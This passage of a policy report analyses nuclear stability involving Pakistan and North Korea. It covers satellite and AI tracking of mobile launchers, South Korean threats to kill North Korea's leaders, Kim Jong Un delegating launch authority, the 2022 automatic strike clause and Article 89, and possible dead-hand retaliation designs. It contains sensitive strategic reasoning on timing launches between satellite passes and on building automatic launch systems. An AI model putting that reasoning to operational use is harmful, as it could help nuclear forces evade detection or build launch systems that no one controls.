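| Lieber and Press | Satellite passes every 24 minutes, plus drones and other sensors | Real-time tracking, on their assumptions |
| US Congressional Budget Office (2007), cited by Fetter and Sankaran | 21 large radar satellites, $66–95 billion over 20 years | Sharp images of a given area 20–40 per cent of the time |
| MacDonald | 50 or more radar satellites, a few hundred billion dollars | Tracking, unless the defender uses countermeasures |
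| Fetter and Sankaran | Hundreds or thousands of small radar satellites | Persistent coverage, but still open to deception |

The objection about cost is getting weaker. The Finnish company ICEYE builds 85 kg radar satellites for $5–10 million each. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that such a satellite surveys about a hundredth as much ground as one in the budget office's design. Matching the 21 large satellites would therefore take about 2,100 small ones, which would cost $10–21 billion, compared with $33–46 billion to design and build the large ones. This crude comparison leaves out launch and operating costs, but it suggests that the cost of surveillance will not protect mobile missiles for long.

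Deception should remain effective for longer. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argues in his 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* that AI can help the side that is hiding as well as the side that is looking, by improving deception. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, doubted that American radar satellites could track China's DF-31 persistently, but did not think the missile's survival was guaranteed, because the United States had so many warheads. Pakistan has less reason to worry about such a large barrage from India.

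Publications from 2025 and 2026 mostly add warnings, not new models of tracking. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that sensors, AI processing and accurate conventional weapons may together put mobile nuclear forces at risk. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* lists the tasks a disarming strike must accomplish simultaneously, including preventing the victim from launching on warning and destroying its submarines and mobile launchers. North Korea and Pakistan have no missile submarines on regular patrol, so a disarming strike against either would involve fewer of these tasks.

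The newsletter writer pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime, where an attacker does not need to track them. He thinks AI could find most dispersed launchers, but that a defender could build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly. If he is right about garrisons, AI may be most useful to an attacker for noticing that launchers are about to leave. This is much easier than following them afterwards because it only requires comparing today's picture of a known base with yesterday's.

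The sceptics have the better argument about a well-trained force that has already dispersed, but Pakistan and North Korea may not have such forces. In a crisis Pakistan would probably have to move its stored warheads as well as its launchers, and a guarded convoy between a storage site and a missile base could reveal both. North Korea's largest launchers are too heavy for many of its roads, so they are closer to the single-road case.

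### Indian satellites over Pakistan

India launched three small radar satellites, RISAT-2B, RISAT-2BR1 and EOS-01, in 2019 and 2020. They pass over the region often, as Pakistan's PRSC-EO3 does. India added a larger radar satellite, EOS-04, in 2022, and also has optical satellites such as Cartosat-3. It lost another radar satellite, EOS-09, when a rocket failed in May 2025. That month the head of India's space agency said that at least ten satellites were working round the clock for strategic purposes, but he gave no revisit times.

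Even on generous assumptions, the three small radar satellites would pass over far too rarely to track a launcher. If each could photograph a particular Pakistani base six times a day, and all the passes were evenly spaced, the gap between images would be 80 minutes. A launcher could drive 53 km in that time, leaving an area of about 8,900 square km to search. Real passes are bunched together, which leaves much longer gaps, and the first two satellites are past their planned five-year lives.

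India plans 52 more surveillance satellites. If all of them carried radar and each gave one useful pass a day, the average gap between passes would fall sharply, to about 20 minutes. That is slightly shorter than the 24 minutes Lieber and Press assume, but a launcher could still move about 14 km in that time. Some of the satellites will be optical, so the true gap will be longer.

In *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Systems and Escalation Risks*, Patil and Rawat (2025) expect satellite sensors to give credible evidence that a regional adversary is preparing a nuclear strike. This is plausible for activity at known bases, even with India's current satellites. But if Pakistan dispersed its launchers in self-defence, it would look very similar from orbit to preparations for a strike.

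### South Korea's 425 satellites

South Korea launched five military reconnaissance satellites between December 2023 and November 2025 under its 425 programme. One carries optical and infrared cameras and the other four carry radar. South Korean officials have said the five together can observe a target in North Korea about every two hours.

In two hours, a launcher moving at 40 km/h could reach any point in an area equal to about a sixth of North Korea. The satellites are therefore more useful for spotting a launcher when it leaves a tunnel to fire than for tracking it on the move. If it stays outside for 20 minutes and the satellites pass every two hours, the chance of a pass in that time is one in six. South Korea plans to add dozens of smaller satellites by about 2030 and cut the interval to 30 minutes, which would raise the chance to two in three. Those odds apply if North Korea picks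 its moment at random, but a crew that knew the satellite schedule could come out just after one pass and finish before the next.

South Korea also has American-made Global Hawk drones, which can watch North Korea for many hours from the southern side of the border. Mountains limit what they can see. For a drone flying at 18 km, a ridge 500 metres high and 200 km away hides nearly 6 km of ground behind it. The United States has many more satellites and shares some of its intelligence, but the allies keep secret how often they can look at a particular valley.

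South Korea has much less time to hit a moving launcher because it has no nuclear warheads. If a conventional warhead can destroy a launcher within 100 metres, a launcher travelling at 40 km/h leaves that radius in nine seconds. Kill Chain, South Korea's plan to strike North Korean missiles before they are launched, therefore works best against parked launchers or the tunnels they use. Hitting a moving launcher would require a drone that could keep watching it and a missile that could accept new coordinates in flight. Fetter and Sankaran say the United States has not given its nuclear missiles this ability because it fears an enemy would interfere with the signal. That risk is easier to accept with a conventional missile.

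### When a state believes it is being tracked

Khan argues that AI can affect nuclear stability in South Asia without being part of any nuclear command system, because "it only has to change perceptions of survivability." A Pakistani planner does not know how good India's software is, since India has no reason to publish its failures and may gain from hinting at successes. If the planner wrongly assumes that the launchers are safe, Pakistan could lose them in a morning. Wrongly assuming that they are in danger uses up fuel and training time and adds some risk of accidents. A cautious planner will therefore prepare for tracking that may not exist.

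The obvious precaution is to move launchers out of garrison sooner. Fetter and Sankaran warn that an enemy who can detect preparations to disperse may see a brief opportunity to attack before the launchers get away. The defender will therefore want to move them before the crisis is serious, or keep some out permanently. Canisterised missiles make both easier. But moving sooner also creates more of the activity that the other side uses satellites to look for.

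Dispersing mobile launchers can lead a state to delegate launch authority, because the measures that hide a launcher also limit its contact with headquarters. A crew that fears revealing its position will listen for orders but not transmit, as a submarine crew does. If the crew chooses its own hiding places to guard against leaks, headquarters may not even know where the launcher is. The longer a crew operates this way, the stronger the case for giving it codes and instructions before it leaves.

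States can also keep central control of their weapons and respond by digging more tunnels, buying more decoys or building more weapons. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) identifies building more weapons as one way to offset better tracking, though the result would be an arms race. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Rodriguez interviewed in November 2025, think AI could encourage riskier nuclear postures even if deterrence holds. For Pakistan and North Korea, tunnels and decoys would probably be a safer response to Indian or South Korean satellites than loosening control of the warheads, but they would be less help to a leader who mainly fears that the enemy is tracking him.

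## Threats to kill North Korea's leaders, and the incentive to delegate

South Korea openly threatens to kill North Korea's leaders with large, accurate conventional missiles if the North attacks it. Because Kim Jong Un alone holds launch authority, the threat gives him a reason to arrange for somebody else to fire if he dies.

### South Korea's stated plans

South Korea calls its defence against the North's missiles the three-axis system. Under Kill Chain, it would destroy missiles and launchers that seemed about to fire. Its missile defences would try to intercept any missiles the North still managed to launch. Under Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation, a plan it announced in 2016, it would then strike the North's leaders and command posts.

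The plans are less distinct than their names suggest. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) describes Kill Chain and the retaliation plan together, as precision strikes on launchers and "decision-making organs". The threat also covers more than nuclear war. Dong-Ilbo's *Hyunmoo-5 missile enters operational deployment* (2026) cites an unnamed military source who said the South would fire dozens of missiles at leadership targets in Pyongyang if the North launched a nuclear attack or attempted a full-scale invasion.

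South Korea has also created organisations for the task. In December 2017 its army formed a special-forces brigade of about 1,000 soldiers to attack the North's leaders and command system in a war. The press calls it the "decapitation unit". The brigade would have to cross some of the world's densest air defences to reach Pyongyang. In October 2024 South Korea set up a Strategic Command to direct its most powerful conventional weapons, including its ballistic missiles.

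Both predate President Lee Jae Myung, who took office in June 2025 and wants better relations with the North. Lee has removed propaganda loudspeakers from the border and proposed reviving a no-fly zone there, but he has continued the missile programme. On 8 October 2026, 17 days after a land mine badly injured two South Korean soldiers near the border, he watched South Korea's first test of a hypersonic glide vehicle and inspected a Hyunmoo-5, the missile built to destroy command bunkers. The Korea Times' *S. Korea conducts 1st test launch of hypersonic glide vehicle* (2026) notes that this was the first time the government had used the name Hyunmoo-5 in a press statement.

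### What the Hyunmoo-5 can do

South Korea began deploying the Hyunmoo-5 missile in late 2025 and expects to finish before President Lee's term ends in June 2030, according to KBS World's *Military Begins Deployment of High-Power Hyunmoo-5 Missile*. Then defence minister Ahn Gyu-back said he wanted a "balance of terror" with the North. The first order is for at least several dozen missiles, and the military hopes to have several hundred, counting later models.

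The warhead weighs up to eight tonnes. Dong-A Ilbo reports that it can destroy bunkers up to 100 metres down, but does not specify whether that means rock or soil. A military official compared its effect to that of a small tactical nuclear weapon, but the comparison holds only for the very smallest of these. At the official's figure of ten times the speed of sound, an eight-tonne warhead would have as much kinetic energy as about 11 tonnes of TNT, and its explosive might add as much again. The Hiroshima bomb was equivalent to about 15,000 tonnes.

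A missile that hit that hard would also lose much of its surprise. Launched at 45 degrees, it needs only about Mach 4 to fly from Seoul to Pyongyang in 3.3 minutes. To arrive at Mach 10 over the same distance, it would have to climb almost vertically to around 600 km and fly for more than 11 minutes. Kim could use that time to move or to send an order, if his radars detected the missile and somebody told him. On the 3.3-minute path, the warhead would have only about a sixth of the kinetic energy, so a deep bunker would be safer.

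Yang Uk of the Asan Institute, a Seoul think tank, thinks several hundred of these missiles could disable Pyongyang's main facilities, but he calls them a deterrent message rather than a weapon for a pre-emptive strike, according to KBS World's *Hyunmoo-5 : l’armée sud-coréenne amorce son déploiement*.

### American plans

The United States has publicly threatened to end the Kim regime if it uses nuclear weapons, including in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review. Its war plans are secret, so most of what outsiders know about decapitation comes from former officials. The Daily Beast's *Trump’s BFF Kim Jong Un Is Panicking After Decapitation Drama* reports that American forces have practised it in annual exercises for years. It quotes Sydney Seiler, a former US national intelligence officer for North Korea, who calls decapitation "the quickest way to terminate a conflict". Joel Wit, a former American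 negotiator, writes in his book *Fallout* that some White House aides believed Kim's death would paralyse his country. These accounts show that American officials have considered killing or capturing Kim, but not that the United States has a current plan to do so outside a war.

### Caracas and Tehran

On 3 January 2026 American forces seized President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela and his wife in Caracas and flew them out of the country. North Korea fired several ballistic missiles the next day. Its foreign ministry called the raid "the most serious form of encroachment of sovereignty", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea 'strongly' denounces U.S. capture of Venezuela's Maduro* (2026). A feature film that North Korean television showed days later is very unlikely to be about Maduro's capture, because there was too little time to make one. The Daily Beast nevertheless says that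 the capture is its subject and treats the film as a sign of Kim's fear.

On 28 February an Israeli airstrike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, at the start of a joint American and Israeli campaign. North Korean state media condemned the war but did not mention his death at first, according to WTOP News' *Después de Irán y Venezuela, Kim Jong Un debe decidir cómo lidiar* (2026). WTOP attributes this to Pyongyang not wanting to remind its people that an enemy can find and kill a supreme leader. On 11 March North Korea's foreign ministry said it respected Iran's choice of a new leader, as quoted in The Straits Times' *North Korea says respects Iran’s choice of new supreme leader*.

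Kim himself spoke about the war on 23 March, accusing the United States of "state terrorism and aggression" without naming President Trump, according to KIOS's *Kim vows to 'irreversibly' cement North Korea's nuclear status* (2026). He also said "the present situation clearly proves" that North Korea was right to keep its nuclear weapons, as Ada Derana's *Kim Jong Un says Iran war justifies North Koreas decision* (2026) reports.

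Neither statement mentions Kim's own safety or who would fire if he died; analysts raise those issues. WTOP states as certain that Kim's circle and bodyguards are studying every detail of the Iranian operation. This is very likely, but the claim rests on no inside information. Hong Min of the Korea Institute for National Unification thinks the leadership regards both attacks with grave concern, according to Blick's *Kim dénonce le 'terrorisme d'Etat' et l'agression américaine*. However, Kim appeared in public within days of Khamenei's death, whereas his father disappeared from public view for several weeks in 2003 after the invasion of Iraq.

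Kim Jong Un also feared assassination before these events. South Korea's intelligence service told parliament in October 2024 that the North had probably tightened his security because of this fear. By October 2025 he had replaced three of the four officials in charge of protecting him, according to KBS World's *Unification Ministry*.

### What Kim would gain by delegating

Suppose a first strike kills Kim or cuts him off from his forces with probability c, and enough of his weapons survive. If only he can order a launch, North Korea retaliates with probability 1 − c. If delegates can take over, and they act with probability d, retaliation fails only when Kim is cut off and the delegates do nothing. The chance of retaliation is then:

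1 − c(1 − d)

With c = 0.6 and d = 0.8, it rises from 40 per cent to 88 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody outside North Korea can estimate either probability with any confidence.

Each delegate is also another person who could launch by mistake, without authority or out of disloyalty. The table assumes that each can launch alone, acts independently of the others, and adds a 1 per cent risk of an unwanted launch in each serious crisis.

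| Delegates | Chance of retaliation | Added risk of an unwanted launch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | – |
| 1 | 88% | 1% |
| 2 | 97.6% | 2% |
| 5 | 99.98% | 4.9% |

Nearly all the benefit comes from the first delegate, while the risk grows with each one added. Real delegates would not be independent, because one missile could kill two of them and one false report could fool them all. The gain also depends on whether the weapons survive. If the strike had an even chance of destroying the whole arsenal, one delegate would raise the chance of retaliation only from 20 to 44 per cent.

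A delegate may also decide not to fire, because retaliating after Kim's death would probably get the delegate killed too. Smith and Bernstein suggest that the United States and South Korea could offer a designated successor a "golden parachute" in return for restraint, and warn lower commanders that they would be held responsible for any nuclear use. If these measures cut d to 0.2, the chance of retaliation would be 52 per cent, not much higher than with no delegate.

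Retaliation after his death would not help Kim, so he gains from delegating launch authority only if it makes his enemies less likely to attack him, and he has to let them know about it. If, hypothetically, delegation lowered the chance of an attack in a crisis from 5 per cent to 2 per cent, it would make him safer only if it raised the chance of an unwanted launch by less than about 3 percentage points, assuming such a launch would be just as fatal to him.

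### Why a dictator fears delegation

Kim risks creating a rival if he lets anyone else launch North Korea's nuclear weapons. That person could threaten him with them, or use them to deter foreign interference in a coup. If the delegate's authority begins when Kim dies, a delegate who conspires to kill him would gain control of the arsenal. A British prime minister who writes a letter of last resort does not face this risk, because a submarine captain cannot use the letter to take over the government.

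Delegation would also weaken the idea that Kim's rule rests on. Smith and Bernstein ask why, if generals are fit to decide on nuclear war, others should not decide less important things. They interpret the unusually high turnover among Kim's senior officers as a sign of distrust. In August 2026 he removed another defence minister, No Kwang-chol, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea replaces defense minister with Kim Song-gi in military reshuffle* (2026). The turnover could have another explanation, since a leader might also rotate officers routinely so that none becomes too powerful. Either way, frequent changes make it harder to keep a trusted and well-trained delegate in place.

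The delegate must also know whether Kim is dead. On 19 October 2026 a Chinese dissident in the United States posted that Kim had died of a brain haemorrhage in a Beijing hospital. The next day, state media published photographs of him at a clothing exhibition (Pyongyang Examiner, 2026, *When Kim Jong Un dies, what happens in the next seven days?*). The day's delay was harmless in peacetime, but if Pyongyang were being bombed and the telephones were down, a delegate might hear the same rumour and have no photograph to disprove it.

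### Bunkers, decoys, heirs and radios

Kim can also protect his ability to retaliate by making himself harder to kill or cut off. To reach the example's 88 per cent without a delegate, he would have to lower c from 60 to 12 per cent. That is a large reduction to expect from bunkers, but each improvement helps without giving anyone else a launch code.

- **Bunkers.** North Korea has many mountains and long experience of tunnelling, and digging deeper may well be cheaper than South Korea's next missile. But a leader under 200 metres of granite still needs a cable or an aerial to reach his forces. An attack that destroyed these would cut him off while he was perfectly safe.
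- **Decoys.** If Kim could be in any of 30 bunkers and each took four missiles to destroy, an enemy with 40 missiles could attack only ten. Its chance of hitting the right one by guessing would be one in three. A spy in his bodyguard would make the other 29 useless.
- **Spare communications.** Extra cables, mobile transmitters and couriers would give an order more ways out of the bunker, and a transmitter crew without the codes could not start a war.

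Naming a successor has greater drawbacks for Kim. Crews have to learn in advance whose orders to obey, so the arrangement could not stay secret for long. Smith and Bernstein add that the successor would need nuclear training and a separate command post. In 2022 most of their interviewees expected Kim to choose his sister, Kim Yo Jong. By 2026 South Korean intelligence believed he had begun to designate his teenage daughter, Ju Ae. Yoo (2026), in *Kim Jong-un's death rumors*, doubts that designating her would ensure a smooth succession, because she has no power base of her own.

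Ju Ae is even less suited to be a nuclear deputy. State photographs in March 2026 showed her watching a missile test by video beside her father, and one strike at such an event could kill both. Iran went eight days without a supreme leader after the airstrike before naming Khamenei's son as his successor, but a mobile missile crew under attack may not survive that long.

### Whether the threats deter

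A threat against Kim personally may deter him better than a threat against his army, since he could lose 100,000 soldiers and remain in power. Seiler thinks the prospect of decapitation would help deter North Korea. Smith and Bernstein add that a promise to end the regime after any nuclear use might lead Kim to keep tight control of launch authority and wait until late in a war to use it. They tentatively rank this arrangement as the least dangerous for the United States and South Korea.

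They also argue that talk of pre-emption, including Kill Chain, could push Kim towards early use and delegation. In a crisis he has to compare his chance of dying if he waits with his chance of dying if he fires first. Massive Punishment and Retaliation favours waiting because it makes firing more dangerous, while Kill Chain makes waiting more dangerous. If Kim thought he had a 95 per cent chance of dying either way, the threat to kill him would no longer restrain him. South Korea built the Hyunmoo-5 to hit missile sites as well as leaders, so he cannot tell from the weapon which plan it is for.

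Killing Kim could also make a war harder to stop. If he had already delegated authority, his death would remove the one person who could order every unit to cease fire. Killing him would then be Seiler's "quickest way to terminate a conflict" only if no nuclear unit had orders to carry on without him. But South Korea cannot easily give up the threat, because it has no nuclear weapons and faces perhaps 60 North Korean warheads. North Korea also practises nuclear strikes on command posts in the South, as *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026) describes.

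Threats to kill North Korea's leaders can prevent some wars but make the remaining ones more likely to turn nuclear. Whether they reduce the risk of nuclear war depends on which effect is larger. If, for example, they halved the yearly chance of war from 2 to 1 per cent but doubled the chance of a war turning nuclear from 30 to 60 per cent, the yearly risk of nuclear war would stay at 0.6 per cent.

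### Evidence that could settle the question

The absence of a North Korean invasion since 2016 is weak evidence that decapitation threats deter, because there was none in the decades before 2016 either. The mine blast of September 2026, which South Korea blames on the North, shows at most that the threats do not prevent small attacks.

Evidence for the opposite view is suggestive but also weak. In March 2026, about three weeks after Khamenei's death, North Korea adopted a constitution that lets Kim delegate nuclear use. In *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*, Bulin calls the change a likely response to the attacks on Maduro and Khamenei. The Institute for the Study of War says it may be a hedge against decapitation, but that it is unclear whether Kim would be willing to delegate in practice. But Kim had already ordered a revision of the constitution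 in January 2024 for other reasons, and no public record shows when the drafters added the power to delegate.

The timing of changes in North Korea's command system could help distinguish between the explanations for delegation. If South Korean weapons drive it, changes should follow milestones such as the Hyunmoo-5's deployment, even under a conciliatory president like Lee. If American behaviour matters more, changes should cluster after events like the raid on Caracas. Changes that followed the arrival of new North Korean battlefield missiles would suggest that Kim wanted flexibility in a war and would have delegated even without threats to his life.

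The most useful evidence of delegation would be a North Korean drill that simulated Kim's death and had somebody else give the launch order. A permanent command post for a deputy, or special training for a few missile units with warheads already fitted, would also be much stronger evidence than a clause in a constitution. Kim's visible response in early 2026 was missile tests, speeches and a new constitution, none of which shows that he gave anyone else the ability to launch.

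## North Korea's automatic retaliation clause and how it could work

In September 2022 North Korea announced that an attack on its nuclear command system would set off an "automatic" nuclear strike. In March 2026 it revised its constitution to let Kim Jong Un delegate the use of nuclear weapons to a command body. Neither text mentions a machine or explains who would give the order if Kim could not.

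### The law of September 2022

North Korea's parliament, the Supreme People's Assembly, passed the nuclear forces law on 8 September 2022. Smith and Bernstein quote its command provisions in a follow-up to their study, 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022):

- The nuclear forces obey the "monolithic command" of the president of state affairs, Kim's state post, who has "all decisive powers" over nuclear weapons.
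- A command organisation, whose members Kim appoints, assists him from the decision to use nuclear weapons through to its execution.
- If an attack places the command system in danger, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance.

An earlier law, from 2013, gave the decision to Kim as supreme commander of the army, according to APLN's *Comparing North Korea’s Nuclear Forces Policy Laws*. He holds both posts, so the change of title did not change who decides. Smith and Bernstein think the change may be a sign that he does not want to give his generals a larger role.

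The condition "placed in danger" applies to the command system, not to Kim himself. An attack that cut every cable to his bunker would meet it even if he were unhurt, but his death from a stroke would not. The attack does not have to be nuclear or successful. On a broad reading, it would be enough for a conventional missile to land near a command post, as India's did at Nur Khan, and a cyberattack might also be enough. On a narrow reading, the attack would have to threaten North Korea's ability to send any launch order.

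The law separately lists the situations in which North Korea may use nuclear weapons. CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* summarizes one as an attack on the nuclear command body that "has been carried out or is imminent". The law therefore lets Kim order a strike before such an attack begins, but the automatic clause seems to apply only after it has begun, because the danger must come from "an attack by hostile forces".

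In their August 2022 study, Smith and Bernstein suggested that the United States and South Korea might attack North Korean communications early in a crisis to stop Kim from sending orders that delegate launch authority. Under the automatic retaliation clause, that attack could itself trigger a nuclear strike.

The law's Korean word for "automatically", *jadongjeogeuro*, is as loose as the English one. Both can describe something that happens without a new decision, even if no machine is involved, as when a lease renews automatically. Smith and Bernstein read the clause in this sense, as an order prepared in advance to fire available weapons at set targets without review by surviving leaders. They also point out that the command organisation keeps "humans in the loop".

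Other specialists read the same sentence differently. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment thought it might mean that a senior official would authorise the strike if Kim died (Smith 2022, *Analysis-Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through in new N.Korea nuclear law*, Reuters). In APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, Lee Sangkyu, of a South Korean defence institute, says that reading it as delegation is an "excessive interpretation". He expects North Korea to eventually try to build something like Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after the leaders were dead. None of them cites evidence from inside North Korea.

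The clause's requirement to launch "immediately" may be the hardest to meet. Smith and Bernstein expect that a leader who kept tight personal control over nuclear weapons would store his warheads apart from his missiles, perhaps with the party guarding the warheads and the army the missiles. If so, nobody could launch at once after a surprise attack, and the clause could work only after Kim had ordered the weapons assembled and dispersed in a crisis. For it to work without that preparation, some crews would need complete weapons in peacetime, and no public evidence establishes that they have them.

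### What Article 89 adds

South Korea's unification ministry released the revised constitution in early May 2026. In the translation by North Korea Leadership Watch, Article 89 gives command of the nuclear forces to the chairman of the State Affairs Commission (the same post as president of state affairs), who "may delegate authority over the use of nuclear weapons" to a state nuclear command body. The article contains nothing about an automatic strike.

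Pyongyang put its own text of the revised constitution online on 11 November. *North Korea posts revised constitution online on propaganda website* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that this text is largely identical to Seoul's version, and *North Korea unveils revised constitution reflecting 'two hostile states' policy* (Korea JoongAng Daily) confirms that it includes the power to delegate. The newspapers disagree about whether Pyongyang added or cut a passage on cabinet meetings, but neither reports a difference in the nuclear clause.

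The word "may" is important because a duty to delegate would weaken Kim, whereas an option to delegate does not until he uses it. The Institute for the Study of War writes at one point that the chairman "should" delegate, but its own comparison of the old and new texts has "may".

The article omits details an officer would need, including whether Kim can delegate authority before a war, whether he can take it back, and whether the command body would vote or follow one person. 38 North's *Quick Take* describes the authority as the power to order a counterstrike, but the published wording does not limit it to counterstrikes.

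It is also unclear what would happen if Kim died without delegating his authority. The articles on the chairman name no acting replacement. The Supreme People's Assembly elects the chairman, and it can meet only if two-thirds of its 687 deputies attend, so electing a successor during a nuclear war would require bringing 458 people together. The party leadership would presumably choose somebody much sooner, but an officer who wanted a lawful order would have nobody to get it from. If Kim had delegated his authority, the command body could give the order, provided officers accepted that the delegation remained valid after his death.

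The body that might take over if Kim were killed would probably be near him, so the same missile could kill its members too. If it is the command organisation of the 2022 law, its members assist Kim throughout a nuclear decision, which is easiest if they are in the same bunker. No public source shows that it has a separate command post.

Analysts disagree about how new the delegation is. 38 North's *Quick Take* considers it highly probable that Article 89 only makes existing war planning public, and adds that the 2022 law already provided for devolved authority. The Institute for the Study of War calls the article North Korea's first mention of delegation in nuclear command. The Institute is right about the wording, since the 2022 law has the command organisation assist Kim, not replace him, and Smith and Bernstein found nothing in it about passing launch authority to a successor. 38 North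 could still be right that the planning already existed, because governments often keep such plans secret for years, but it cites no evidence of an earlier plan.

*Quick Take* also argues that the released text probably merges revisions from several parliamentary sessions since 2021. The 2023 constitution did not mention delegation, so North Korea added the provision between then and March 2026, possibly well before Khamenei's death.

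### How an old law became news

North Korea's provision for an automatic nuclear strike dates from September 2022, though many reports in May 2026 announced it as new. Reuters quoted the sentence containing the words "automatically and immediately" on 9 September 2022, the day after the law passed, and Davenport (2022) quoted it a month later in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*. Among the 2026 reports, IBTimes UK's *Launch to Whom?* attributes those words to a "revised Article 3". ARY News' *North Korea amends law to launch Nukes if Leader attacked* and Militarnyi's *North Korea Enshrines Nuclear Retaliation if Kim Jong Un Assassinated*, which relays the Daily Mail, both describe Article 3 as updated.

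The mistake probably arose because journalists used the old law to explain the new constitution. The headline of Bulin's article places the automatic strike in the constitution, although the article correctly attributes the wording to the nuclear policy law. Similarly, bne IntelliNews' *North Korea changes constitution to trigger nuclear strike* mentions the 2022 law in its text, but its headline presents the trigger as new.

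The automatic clause was already more than three years old when misreporting made it look as if North Korea had built what IBTimes UK called a "dead man's switch" in response to the killing of Iran's leader. Kim's 2022 speech about the clause had named South Korea's Kill Chain as a justification for his nuclear programme. The 2026 change was a rule that lets Kim delegate authority to other people. Even careful commentary can confuse the two. In *North Korea adds territorial clause, expands nuclear powers* (Kwon, 2026), Park Won-gon, a professor at Ewha Womans University, said the new framework could let a nuclear response proceed automatically if Kim could not decide. That could happen only if Kim had already delegated the authority and somebody then used it.

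### Haekpangasoe, the "nuclear trigger"

North Korea calls its national system for controlling nuclear weapons Haekpangasoe, or "nuclear trigger". Nearly everything outsiders know about it comes from North Korean state media, which present every drill as a success.

| Date | What state media reported | Was the system named? |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Two days of practice in sending and authenticating nuclear orders, then a missile launch with a mock warhead | No |
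| April 2024 | First test of the "nuclear trigger", with four 600 mm rockets | Yes |
| May 2025 | Another drill, with 600 mm rockets and short-range ballistic missiles | Yes |
| February 2026 | A party congress plan to activate and test-run an integrated nuclear crisis response system | Yes |

The March 2023 exercise gives the most detail about procedure. North Korea Leadership Watch's *KJU Supervises Tactical Nuclear Counterattack Drill* reports that on the first day units rehearsed issuing and receiving a nuclear attack order in simulated emergencies and switching quickly to a nuclear attack. The next morning they inspected the "final nuclear attack order authentication and the launch approval system" and fired a missile from a silo. A force needs these steps if it waits for a valid order from a person. Kim attended with his daughter and his defence minister, and the published account doesn't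 show crews practising how to act without him.

The drill of 22 April 2024 began with training in raising the alert level, according to NK News. *North Korea Pledges Nuclear Buildup* (Davenport, 2024) describes Haekpangasoe as a system that lets rocket launchers switch from conventional to nuclear shells. If so, it covers the battlefield weapons that Kim would find hardest to control in a war, because there would be many of them, spread out and close to the enemy. A reliable central network could let him keep launch authority over these weapons himself, so Haekpangasoe may be as much an alternative to delegating that authority as a way of delegating it.

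In February 2026, North Korea was still planning to activate the system, according to *North Korea Seeks Nuclear Recognition for U.S. Talks* (Davenport, 2026). That suggests the complete network was not yet working almost two years after its first announced test.

The Swedish Institute of International Affairs says Haekpangasoe is designed to ensure "automated and prompt nuclear responses". "Automated" is probably the institute's word, not North Korea's, because it does not appear in the state media passages that Davenport and North Korea Leadership Watch quote, and another summary of the congress report describes the system as working "promptly and accurately". Even if North Korea used the word, it could have been referring only to a support network, like the one Pakistan's military called "fully automated".

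### Four possible designs

North Korea could carry out its automatic clause in several ways, and only one of them removes people from the decision.

| Design | Inputs | Remaining human step | Likely failure | Fit with North Korean technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing orders to named officers | Written plan, codes, news of an attack | An officer judges that the condition has been met and fires | The officer hesitates or misjudges a limited attack | Very good |
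| Authority that passes when contact is lost | Regular messages from Kim and a clock | A delegate decides whether to fire | A broken link looks like a dead leader | Good, if communications are dependable |
| Perimeter-like system | Activation in a crisis, sensors, loss of contact | Leaders switch it on; a bunker crew decides | The crew dies, or launchers miss the signal | Possible, but hard to test |
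| Sensors that trigger a launch | Shock, radiation, loss of contact | None after activation | Wrong or missing readings, with nobody to intervene | Poor |

Standing orders would need little more than paper, codes and telephones. In Smith and Bernstein's "automaticity" model, Kim would have to send the order himself, which he could not do if the first missile arrived without warning. To cover that case, officers must already hold the plan and the codes, which brings back the danger that one of them will use the weapons against Kim's wishes. He could divide the codes between a party official and a general, but if each had an 80 per cent chance of surviving and being willing to act, the chance that both would be able and willing is only 64 per cent.

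A fixed plan also suits only one kind of war, because officers would fire at the same targets after a limited South Korean raid as after an American invasion. Smith and Bernstein call this a "spasm" strategy, a term from the American strategist Herman Kahn for inflicting the greatest possible damage without considering what comes next. North Korea also trains to use small nuclear weapons on the battlefield, which takes judgement about targets and timing. Smith and Bernstein therefore think North Korea may be moving towards a hybrid, with some authority delegated for short-range weapons and an automatic order for long-range ones.

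Under one possible arrangement, Kim's headquarters would send regular messages, and if they stopped, someone else would have the authority to order a launch. Some of Smith and Bernstein's interviewees suggested a strict version for submarines, in which captains would fire unless they received a "no-go" order within a set time. Others thought this too risky for Pyongyang.

The designer has to choose how long the silence must last before the weapons are released. If an enemy destroyed a tenth of the remaining launchers every hour, 81 per cent would be left after two hours, 53 per cent after six and 8 per cent after a day. A two-hour limit would save most of the launchers, but a power failure could then start a nuclear war. A one-day limit would allow time for repairs but might leave very little to fire. Panda imagined a version in which a senior party official, rather than a timer, would release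 the weapons by confirming that Kim had been killed in a war. This could take longer, but the official could send someone to find out why communications had failed.

**A Perimeter-like system.** Lee describes Perimeter as automatic. If an American attack disabled the Soviet command system, a special missile would launch and broadcast the firing order to all surviving missiles. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, described a larger role for people. Leaders would switch the system on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and contact with the general staff was lost, a small crew in a deep bunker would decide whether to launch the command missiles.

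North Korea's small size would make the broadcast fairly easy. A missile with a range of 300 km, fired almost straight up, would reach a height of about 150 km and spend nearly five minutes above 50 km. At 50 km, its radio signal could reach receivers about 800 km away, enough to cover the whole country, although launchers in tunnels or deep valleys might miss it. North Korea would find it harder to prove that the whole chain worked. If it tested the transmitter in flight, the United States and South Korea could record the signal and look for ways to jam it.

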